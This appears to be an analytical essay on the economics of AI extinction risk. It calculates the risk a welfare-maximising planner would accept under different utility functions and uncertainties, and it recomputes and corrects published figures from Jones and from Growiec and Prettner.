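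*The Paradox of Doom* develops the evolutionary argument that children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. For someone who cares only about their own life, the two risks are equivalent because either would end it. For someone who cares as much about their descendants as themselves, in a constant population, only extinction risk remains in the discount rate. Genes fall between these cases, because a child carries only half of a parent's genes and so only partly replaces the parent. Growiec and Prettner quote the economist Arthur Robson, who wrote in 2001 that "a gamble that is idiosyncratic is strictly preferred to one that is aggregate". In an idiosyncratic gamble, each person wins or loses separately.

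To see why, suppose one in ten members of a family line dies young in every generation, and the others have enough children to replace them. The line continues at the same size indefinitely. If instead each generation has a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying young, the average number of early deaths is the same, but the line has only a 35% chance of lasting ten generations. Natural selection would favour people who feared the second risk more than the first.

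Evolution may explain why people dread extinction, but that does not show that a planner should share the feeling. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest that a stronger dread of extinction would simply raise the discount rate. That works for a danger that continues year after year, but not for a single risk on the day of adoption. In that case, a higher discount rate makes later losses matter less, and at γ = 2 it raises the cutoff, so a planner who feared extinction more would accept a higher risk of it.

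A better way to include the dread is to give extinction a negative value instead of zero. Suppose the planner regards extinction as twice as bad as losing all the welfare that people would have had without AI. The rule becomes (1 − δ) × W_A − δ × W₀ ≥ W₀, and the cutoff is (W_A − W₀)/(W_A + W₀). For 10% growth at γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff falls from 29% to 17%, which is still about seven times the 2.5% for growth alone.

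## Calculating when the benefit model and the utility function are uncertain

Each cutoff so far assumes a particular path for consumption and a particular utility function. A planner who is unsure of these can assign probabilities to several paths and functions, but should average welfare across them before calculating the cutoff. Averaging the cutoffs instead gives a different answer.

### Average welfare, then the cutoff

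Suppose welfare is 100 without AI and zero after extinction, and AI is equally likely to double welfare or leave it unchanged. The highest acceptable extinction risk is 50% if AI doubles welfare and zero if it doesn't, which averages 25%. But the planner should accept a risk of up to 33%, because expected welfare with AI is 150 if humanity survives, and a two-thirds chance of 150 is worth 100.

When the models differ only in welfare with AI, averaging their cutoffs always gives a result that is too cautious. The correct cutoff weights each model's cutoff by the model's probability times its welfare with AI, so a model with higher welfare gets more weight.

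A similar mistake is to treat the average result of a simulation as the best choice under uncertainty. For a 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones drew ten million random sets of values for the extinction risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns, then found the best level of spending for each set. The best levels averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and a third of them were zero. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported the average as "optimal spending". But each run gives the best level for someone who knows the values in that run. A planner who didn't know them would have to pick one level for all the runs, and with Jones's ranges the best single level is about 10.6% of GDP.

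### A mixture of benefit models

The probabilities in the next table are made up for illustration. The singularity stops at a million times today's consumption.

| Benefit from AI | Probability | Welfare, log utility | Welfare, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump of 10% | 60% | 354.8 | 327.3 |
| Growth of 10% a year | 30% | 550 | 341.7 |
| Immediate singularity, capped | 10% | 990.8 | 350 |
| Average with AI | | 476.9 | 333.9 |
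| Without AI | | 350 | 325 |
| **Cutoff** | | **27%** | **2.7%** |

Averaging the separate cutoffs would have given 18% under log utility and 2.6% at γ = 2. The error from averaging is small at γ = 2 because welfare is nearly the same in every row.

Under log utility, the singularity supplies half of the expected gain despite having only a 10% probability, so the extinction risk cutoff depends on how high consumption can go. The cutoff is 23% if consumption is capped at 10,000 times today's level and 36% if it is capped at a trillion times. With no cap it is 100%, even if the singularity has only a one-in-a-billion chance. At γ = 2, removing the cap does not change the cutoff.

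The planner should rely on the average only if it must commit before learning which model is correct. With a 10% risk and logarithmic utility, adopting at once gives an expected welfare of 429. If the planner could first learn the correct model without giving anything up, and refuse an AI that brought only the 10% jump, expected welfare would be 448. At γ = 2 and a 3% risk, a planner who does not know the correct model should refuse AI, but would adopt it after learning that fast growth or a singularity was coming. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its harms are hard to reverse.

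### A mixture of utility functions

Suppose the planner is sure of 10% growth but assigns a 10% probability to log utility being right and 90% to γ = 2. Welfare without AI is 0.1 × 350 + 0.9 × 325 = 327.5. With AI it is 0.1 × 550 + 0.9 × 341.7 = 362.5. The cutoff is 9.7%, about twice the 4.9% for γ = 2 alone.

This planner behaves like someone with a single utility function whose curvature falls as people get richer. The curvature is 1.9 at today's consumption, 1.5 at nine times today's and close to 1 at a hundred times. The 10% credence in log utility therefore amounts to a guess about how much extra consumption is worth to people far richer than people today.

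Calculating the cutoff from the average γ is another mistake. A planner who gives equal credence to γ = 1, 2 and 3 has an average γ of 2, but their cutoff for 10% growth is 18%, which differs from the cutoff at γ = 2.

For a singularity with no cap on consumption, any credence in log utility makes the cutoff 100%, because a small share of infinite welfare is still infinite. Capping consumption at a million times today's level lowers the cutoff to 21% if the planner has 10% credence in log utility, and to 8.7% if that credence is 1%. Even permanent 10% growth has a cutoff of 100% if the planner gives any credence to γ = 0.7.

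Growiec and Prettner call unbounded utility "counterfactual". A planner who agrees with them gives no credence to log utility, which is unbounded. That is hard to justify when Chetty's central estimate of γ is 1, the value that gives log utility.

### Putting two utility functions on one scale

Log welfare and γ = 2 welfare must be in a common unit before they can be added. The standard calibration provides one by making an extra dollar equally valuable under both functions at today's average consumption of $40,000.

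At any other income, the functions give different values for an extra dollar. For someone living on $10,000 a year, it is worth four times as much under γ = 2 as under log utility. If the planner instead scaled the functions to give a dollar the same value at that income, the γ = 2 figures would shrink to a quarter of their size and log utility would have more influence.

| Income at which both functions value a dollar equally | Cutoff for 10% growth |
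|---|---|
| $400,000 | 5.4% |
| $40,000 | 9.7% |
| $10,000 | 18% |

Philosophers face the same problem when acting on several moral theories at once. The standard proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness: score each action under every theory, average the scores weighted by credence in each theory, and choose the action with the highest average. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) warns that a theory gets too much weight if its scores are in smaller units, because the numbers are then larger. It also warns that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology (which judges acts by duties) may have no common scale. It suggests averaging scores across the theories that can be compared and using another method for the rest.

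Log utility and γ = 2 look comparable because both describe how the same people value consumption, and both match the same evidence on what Americans pay for safety. This is a reason, though not proof, for setting the scale at today's American income. A planner who worried mainly about the world's poor could reasonably choose a lower income.

Averaging the cutoffs from the two utility functions is equivalent to rescaling the functions so that welfare with AI is the same under both. For 10% growth, this gives a cutoff of 8.0%. It also avoids infinities, so the cutoff for an uncapped singularity is 16% instead of 100%. But the exchange rate between the functions then depends on which technology the planner is considering, even though the value of a dollar has not changed.

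### Small chances of enormous value

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that slightly favours the left room, and 1% in a deontological theory that favours the right room and gives both actions scores hundreds or thousands of times larger. If the robot maximises expected choiceworthiness, it goes to the right room. The paper calls this problem fanaticism and proves that no method can be more vulnerable to it than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

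One proposal is to use the median score, weighted by credence, or an average that leaves out extreme scores. With 90% credence in γ = 2, the median planner ignores log utility and has a cutoff of 4.9% for 10% growth. But the cutoff jumps from 4.9% to 36% as credence in log utility passes one half. Below that point, the size of the possible gain makes no difference, which seems wrong when the stakes are the reason for making the calculation.

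An older reply is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people treat any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. This rule doesn't help a planner with 10% credence in log utility, because 10% is far above the threshold. The rule's result also depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. A 10% chance of a singularity in the next 30 years is a chance of about one in 110,000 on any given day, so a planner who considered each day separately would ignore it.

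Large stakes can also favour caution. Suppose a planner is sure that γ = 2 but has 10% credence in a discount rate of 0.1% instead of 2%. The lower rate makes an endless future worth about 20 times as much, and the cutoff for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 1.9%. If the lower rate were zero, any credence in it would bring the cutoff to zero. A planner with some credence in log utility and some in zero discounting would have infinite welfare with and without AI, so the cutoff would be undefined.

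Neither the median nor a probability threshold is convincing enough to replace averaging. It is more useful to cap consumption at a level physics might allow and report how much the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk changes with the cap.

### When the risk comes with the benefit

All these mixtures assume that extinction is equally likely whichever benefit AI would have brought, but Jones considers large gains and extinction risk "correlated".

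Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is safe and raises consumption once by 10%, and a 10% chance that it brings a singularity, with consumption capped at a million times today's level. All of the extinction risk is in the singularity case.

1. Under log utility, average welfare with AI, before allowing for extinction, is 0.9 × 354.8 + 0.1 × 990.8 = 418.4. That is 68.4 more than without AI.
2. If the risk were the same in both cases, extinction would cost 418.4 on average. The cutoff would be 68.4/418.4, or 16%.
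3. If only the singularity is dangerous, extinction always destroys a future worth 990.8. The acceptable total risk is 68.4/990.8, or 6.9%.

At γ = 2 the gain is 4.5, and the two cutoffs are 1.4% and 1.3%. Correlation makes little difference at this γ because the future with a singularity is worth only a little more than the others.

Without a cap on consumption, the log planner would accept any total risk below 10%, instead of any below 100%, because extinction can happen only if the singularity does, which has a 10% probability.

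In this example, a total risk of 6.9% means a 69% chance that the singularity, if it came, would kill everyone. At γ = 2, that chance is 13%. *The Economics of p(doom)* distinguishes the chance of extinction this century from the chance of extinction given that transformative AI arrives, and the same distinction matters for forecasts such as Hinton's 10%. If 10% is the total risk, a planner in this example should refuse AI under either utility function. If it is the risk given a singularity, the total risk is 1% and the planner should adopt AI.

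The 13% is well above the 7.1% cutoff for a singularity alone, because the planner has to accept or refuse the safe jump and the singularity together. A planner who could take the jump and stop before the singularity would accept a risk of at most 6.5% to go further. Any way of separating safe uses of AI from dangerous ones therefore lowers the risk worth taking.

### Which uncertainties matter most

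The next table starts from the 60/30/10 mixture of benefits, with 10% credence in log utility and 90% in γ = 2, which gives a cutoff of 5.9%. Each row changes one assumption. The ranges are a matter of judgement, and widening a row's range would move it up the table.

| Assumption | Range | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI also halves the death rate | no / yes | 5.9% / 31% |
| Credence in log utility | 0 / 50% | 2.7% / 17% |
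| Income at which both functions value a dollar equally | $400,000 / $10,000 | 3.0% / 12% |
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 10 / 3 | 3.8% / 10% |
| Probability of a singularity, at the expense of the jump | 1% / 20% | 3.9% / 8.2% |
| Probability of 10% growth, at the expense of the jump | 10% / 50% | 4.2% / 7.7% |
| Cap on consumption, as a multiple of today's | 10,000 / a trillion | 5.3% / 7.8% |
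| Where the risk falls | only in the singularity / in every case | 5.0% / 5.9% |

Assumptions about medicine and the utility function matter more to the acceptable extinction risk than the growth forecasts economists mostly argue about. Even a 10% chance that AI halves the death rate raises the highest risk worth accepting from 5.9% to 9.2%. The cap on utility has a small effect over this range, but removing it raises the acceptable risk to 100%.

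### Planners who distrust their own probabilities

A figure such as 60% or 10% is a guess. According to *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, economists have generally assumed that a planner knows enough to find the best action. Economists use the term "ambiguity" for situations where the probabilities are unknown.

In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, New York Fed economist Danial Lashkari suggests that a planner might judge each action by the worst probability of catastrophe in a plausible set. He has doubts about the surveys that supply such probabilities, and lists overconfidence and question framing among the possible biases in a survey of 2,778 AI experts. If plausible estimates ran from 1% to 10%, this planner would compare 10% with the cutoff. Applying the same rule to the benefits means assuming the 10% jump, which gives a cutoff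 of 1.3% under log utility and 0.69% at γ = 2. The planner no longer has to choose probabilities, but the decision depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate.

Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, studies a less extreme rule. AI is only his opening example, but the rule fits Jones's choice. The planner imagines an adversary who shifts the probabilities against whatever policy the planner picks and pays a penalty for moving them away from the experts' models. A number λ sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller λ means less trust in the models. With a single model, the cutoff becomes

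δ* = (e^(−W₀/λ) − e^(−W_A/λ))/(1 − e^(−W_A/λ)).

If λ equals welfare without AI, the cutoff for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.8% at γ = 2 and from 36% to 20% under log utility. With λ at a fifth of that level, the cutoffs are 0.15% and 0.64%. With the larger λ, the cutoff for an uncapped singularity under log utility is 37%, because this rule limits the value of total welfare even when utility has no limit. The cutoffs depend so heavily on λ that the rule is of little practical use without evidence about λ. Mudekereza describes a way to estimate λ from people's choices, but no one has made choices about extinction that could be used to estimate it.

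His main result concerns a planner who must combine the beliefs of people who disagree. If the planner wants protection against mistaken models and respects preferences on which everyone agrees, the planner always adopts one person's beliefs rather than blending everyone's. Mudekereza lets the planner pick the beliefs under which the best policy gives the highest welfare. If three experts put the extinction risk at 1%, 10% and 50%, a planner considering 10% growth at γ = 2 would therefore adopt the 1% estimate, which is odd for someone who wants protection against mistaken models.

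Blending becomes possible if people have different tastes and share some beliefs. But when the planner has to use all the beliefs that people share, the weight on each person's model varies with the policy. The planner might then use one extinction probability to judge a fast AI rollout and another to judge a slow one. Mudekereza's 2026 revision, retitled *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, keeps the result with the qualification that it holds "under several desiderata".

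The theorem allows the mixtures above if the probabilities express one planner's own uncertainty, but it is a problem for a planner who gets the 60%, 30% and 10% by polling economists on which model they favour.

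## Checking a published figure

In Jones's model, a planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts at most 0.28%, even though AI brings three times as much growth in their model. A reader can recompute both figures with a calculator and find the assumption that produced each.

### The one-in-three figure and its reception

In his 2023 paper, Jones concluded that a planner with log utility should accept "a 1 in 3 chance of ending human existence" for a two-in-three chance of a 55-fold rise in living standards. He had presented the result that May, and the summary from Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, includes the log-utility condition. The quotation reached many more people in June 2026, when people learned that he was joining Anthropic.

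The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) quoted the whole sentence in *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*. The Argentine site Info San Pedro, drawing on the Financial Times, left out the words about log utility but said that the figure came from a theoretical exercise and was not a prediction. Коваленко (2026), in *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* ("An 'acceptable' 33% chance of human extinction") in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, kept the log utility condition in the quotation and then wrote that Jones considers a 33% chance acceptable.

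Jones made no such claim about his own view, and he called the paper's yearly risks "completely made up". He told SIEPR that the result was surprising and attributed it to people with log preferences in the simple model.

Contropiano's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian commentary, compares the appointment to a defendant hiring the judge. It explains the mathematics better than the news reports do, noting that the answer depends most on the form of the utility function.

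In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his summer article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) discloses that Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proofs. He has been on leave from Stanford and employed by Anthropic since 30 June 2026. In the 2023 paper, he declared that he had nothing to disclose. He presented the one-in-three result three years before Anthropic approached him, so the job is unlikely to have shaped it.

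Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, gave the fullest popular account in his newsletter, Platypus Economics, in September 2026. He discloses that Jones, a friend, now works at Anthropic. He explains that the bet is worth taking only under log utility. His planner ends up about 45 times richer and Jones's 55 times, because Wolfers compounds 10% growth once a year and Jones compounds it continuously, but the risk is 33% in both calculations.

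### Recomputing the one in three

Both Wolfers and Info San Pedro present the 40 years as part of the scenario. In Jones's simple model, the 40 years is a result, because the planner chooses how long to run the AI. Here h is the yearly risk, as distinct from the one-time risk δ.

1. The planner stops when the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to g/h years of consumption, which under log utility means log c = g/h − 6.
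2. At a growth rate of g, this takes T = (g/h − 6)/g years.
3. The accumulated risk is 1 − e^(−hT), and hT = 1 − 6h/g.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, hT is 0.4, which reproduces Jones's 33%. The next table changes only the yearly risk.

| Yearly risk | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million-fold | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
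| 1.25% | 20 | 7.4-fold | 22% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 1.9-fold | 9.5% |
| 2% | 0 | none | 0% |

The safer the AI, the more total risk the planner accepts, because a safer AI is worth running for much longer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%. If the yearly risk is above 10%/6, or 1.67%, the planner never runs the AI. Jones's two examples, 1% and 2%, fall on either side of that threshold, and he concluded that decisions under log utility are very sensitive to the size of the danger. The 1% is one of the numbers he made up, and a headline that gives the 33% without it omits the number the result depends on most.

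The 33% is also below the highest risk the planner would accept in a single gamble. In this model, which uses log utility, the 55-fold rise in consumption permanently lifts utility from 6 to 10, so a planner offered that rise all at once would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%. A planner who stops at 33% has an expected utility of 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, about the same as from a safe doubling of consumption.

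Changing the other inputs lowers the figure quickly. With the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which makes v about 8.6, the planner runs the AI for 14 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 13%. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the planner accepts 4%.

Jones's simple model also leaves out ordinary growth, so without AI, consumption stays at today's level forever. Suppose instead that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, as in his fuller model, and by 10% a year only while AI is running. The discount rate is 2% and utility is logarithmic.

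1. One more year of AI leaves people about 8% richer in every later year than ordinary growth would. That is worth 0.08 × 50 = 4 units of welfare.
2. The same year brings a 1% chance of losing the whole future, which is worth 350 at today's consumption and 350 + 50 × log c once consumption has risen to c.
3. The gain and the loss are equal when log c = 1, which takes ten years.

The planner now stops after ten years instead of 40, with consumption 2.7 times today's level, and accepts a total risk of 9.5%. Running the AI for the full 40 years gives an expected welfare of 343, or 403 if the 10% growth continued afterwards without any danger. Never starting gives 350. At γ = 2, the first year of AI gains 2 units and loses 3.25, so the planner never starts. Wolfers writes that the bet is worth taking under log utility. That is true in Jones's simple model, but with these numbers it is false once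 the alternative is ordinary growth.

Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending instead addresses how much to pay to lower the risk. Wolfers draws on it to conclude that society should spend far more on AI safety than it does now.

### Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%

The baseline in *The Economics of p(doom)*, as revised on 24 April 2026, uses 30% growth with AI, 1.75% growth without it and a 3% discount rate. Growiec and Prettner compare welfare with and without AI in the same way as Jones does in his yes-or-no choice. Their table lists tolerated risks of 0.453642 under log utility, 0.00280447 at γ = 1.5 and 0.00001150 at γ = 2.

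These are probabilities, equal to 45%, 0.28% and 0.00115%. In the text beside the table, however, Growiec and Prettner write that the planner would accept a risk of no more than "about 0.0028%" at γ = 1.5. They added a percent sign to the probability without multiplying it by 100. They give the correct figure, 0.28%, in their later discussion. Anyone quoting the earlier passage would understate the cutoff a hundredfold.

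The table contains another slip. At γ = 1.5 and a 1% discount rate, the entries for 5% and 10% growth are both 0.00169261, though doubling the growth rate should raise the tolerated risk. Recomputing gives 0.00114 for 5% growth and confirms the entry for 10%. The related table, which adds a small risk of later extinction, has 0.0011255 in the corresponding cell, which fits the recomputed value. Neither slip affects the main results.

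### Finding the zero point

Recomputing those entries requires a number that Growiec and Prettner do not state. Their utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

which is zero at C = 1. They write that they start from today's consumption level but give no figure for it. The log entries reveal it. Under log utility today's utility is simply L, the logarithm of today's consumption, so the cutoff is

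δ* = (g_A − g₀)/(r × L + g_A).

1. Put in their growth and discount rates, which gives 0.2825/(0.03 × L + 0.30).
2. Set this equal to their 0.453642 and solve, which gives L = 10.758.
3. Undo the logarithm: e^10.758 is about 47,000.

A match in one cell could be a coincidence, so the guess needs testing on others. With L = 10.758, the formula gives 0.0872 for 5% growth, exactly as in the paper's table. Starting from 47,000 also reproduces 0.0028045 at γ = 1.5 and 0.0000115 at γ = 2. The 47,000 looks like consumption per person in dollars in a rich country, although the paper defines C as humanity's consumption.

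If utility at γ = 2 is 1 − 1/C, with C in dollars a year, then life is no better than death when consumption falls to one dollar a year. Someone living on $47,000 a year already has 99.998% of the highest possible utility. The extinction risk worth accepting can't exceed the share of maximum utility that people lack, so no AI, even one that brought infinite consumption at once, could justify a risk above about 0.0021%. The growth forecast therefore has little effect on the cutoff.

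The value of a year of life shows how strange this is. At γ = 2 it equals C − 1, or about 47,000 years of consumption ($2.2 billion), compared with 6 years (about $250,000) in Jones's calibration. At γ = 1.5 it is 432 years of consumption ($20 million). Under log utility it is 10.8 years, which is high but believable.

A person with the γ = 2 function who expected to live on $47,000 a year would permanently give up 82% of that consumption to avoid a single one-in-10,000 chance of dying. With γ still at 2 and v = 6, the person would give up 0.06%. People do not give up four fifths of their income to avoid risks that small, so the first function cannot describe them.

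In a footnote, Growiec and Prettner describe C as total consumption divided by the minimum needed to survive, which would make the result independent of the currency. This works only if the minimum is realistic, and 1/47,000 of today's consumption is too little to survive on. The next table repeats their baseline with the same person's consumption measured in different units, and then with v set to 6.

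| How today's consumption enters | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cents: 4,700,000 | 37% | 0.028% | 0.0000115% |
| In dollars: 47,000 (matches the paper) | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| In thousands of dollars: 47 | 68% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Set to 1, with v = 6 | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |

The first three rows describe the same world, yet at γ = 2 the cutoff changes by a factor of 100,000. The third row also applies if survival takes $1,000 a year. Even then, a year of life at γ = 2 is worth 46 years of consumption, so the function still overstates the loss from extinction.

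The last row adds the constant that the calibration of v requires. At γ = 2 the constant is 7, as in Jones's model, and at γ = 1.5 it is 8. For γ = 1.5 the steps are:

1. Welfare without AI is 8/0.03 − 2/(0.03 + 0.5 × 0.0175) = 215.1.
2. Welfare with AI is 8/0.03 − 2/(0.03 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 255.6.
3. The cutoff is 1 − 215.1/255.6, or 16%.

This reverses Growiec and Prettner's verdict for many readers. They prefer γ = 1.5 and list several estimates of extinction risk around 10%. A planner who believed a 10% estimate should clearly refuse AI under their cutoff of 0.28%, but should accept it with v = 6. At v = 10 the cutoff is 10.4%, so the decision would be close. Their conclusion that AI must be "almost" completely safe therefore depends much more on the dollar-a-year zero point than on γ being above 1. At γ = 2 the planner should still refuse a 10% risk, but the cutoff is 7.8%, so the case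 is no longer overwhelming.

The result about delayed extinction changes too. In the baseline, the planner would develop an AI certain to end humanity only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. With v = 6, the minimum delay falls to 63 years. Few people would call that acceptable, but the result follows from discounting at 3%, which gives everything after year 63 only 15% of the total weight.

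### Which of their conclusions survive

Growiec and Prettner also argue that society spends far too little on AI safety, and the zero point matters much less to that. They use log utility for this part. The share of consumption that a planner would give up every year, forever, to remove an immediate extinction risk p is

1 − e^(−p × (v + g_A/r)).

With their inputs, v is 10.8 and g_A/r is 10, so the share for a 10% risk is 87.5%, as they report. Setting v to 6 lowers it to 80%. Both figures are far above actual spending, but they hold only if the money removes the risk completely.

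Their illustration using the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate needs more care. LeCun puts the chance of AI causing extinction below 0.01%, and they write that even this very low estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption a year. Their calculation uses a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, but both risks apply only after AI has taken over. In their scenario matching LeCun's estimate, the chance of a takeover is one in 200. At 30% growth and 3% discounting, their formula gives 25% of consumption for the two 1% risks and 0.2% for an immediate total risk of 0.01%. The 25% is what a planner would give up once a takeover was certain, so the 0.2% is closer to what LeCun's estimate would justify today.

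### A level gain that looks like growth

Treating a one-time gain as lasting growth can inflate Acemoglu's estimate. Neither of these papers contains that mistake, but it is just as easy to make with their formulas. For example, by Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of one half, perfect automation of a fifth of the economy would raise output by 25%, which is a one-time gain.

That is about 2.2 percentage points of extra growth a year over ten years, and a report might well quote it that way. A reader who assumed permanent growth of 4.2% would get a cutoff of 14% under log utility and 2.7% at γ = 2. If growth returns to 2% after the tenth year, as the formula implies when automation stops, the cutoffs are 2.8% and 1.3%. The quickest check is to look for the date when the extra growth ends.

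### Warning signs

The table lists signs that a published cutoff needs checking. The causes are the usual ones, and more than one can apply at once.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A cutoff near 100% | Utility has no upper limit, or a very distant one, and consumption becomes infinite or nearly so | Cap consumption at a finite level and see how far the cutoff falls |
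| An infinite sum, or an entry such as "not defined" | With γ below 1, the discount rate is no higher than (1 − γ) × g; with γ of 1 or above, it has fallen to zero or below | Compare r with (1 − γ) × g on the paths with and without AI |
| A vanishingly small cutoff | The zero point of utility lies far below today's consumption, or the discount rate is close to zero | Calculate v at today's consumption; a value in the hundreds or thousands is a mistake |
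| An answer that changes with the unit of money | The constant in the utility function stays the same when the unit changes | Recompute with consumption in thousands of dollars |
| A negative cutoff for a technology that makes people richer | The constant is missing, so life counts as worse than death | Check that today's utility is above zero |
| A growth figure that is really a level gain | Someone divided a total gain by a number of years | Find out whether the extra growth ends, and use the level-jump formula if it does |
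| Two versions of a result that differ by a factor of 100 | A probability has acquired a percent sign | Recompute one cell of the table |
| A total risk quoted without a yearly risk | The planner in the model chooses how long to run the AI | Change the yearly risk and recompute the number of years |
| A very low risk that justifies very high spending | The risk applies only after an AI takeover, and the headline estimate covers every future | Multiply by the probability that the takeover happens |
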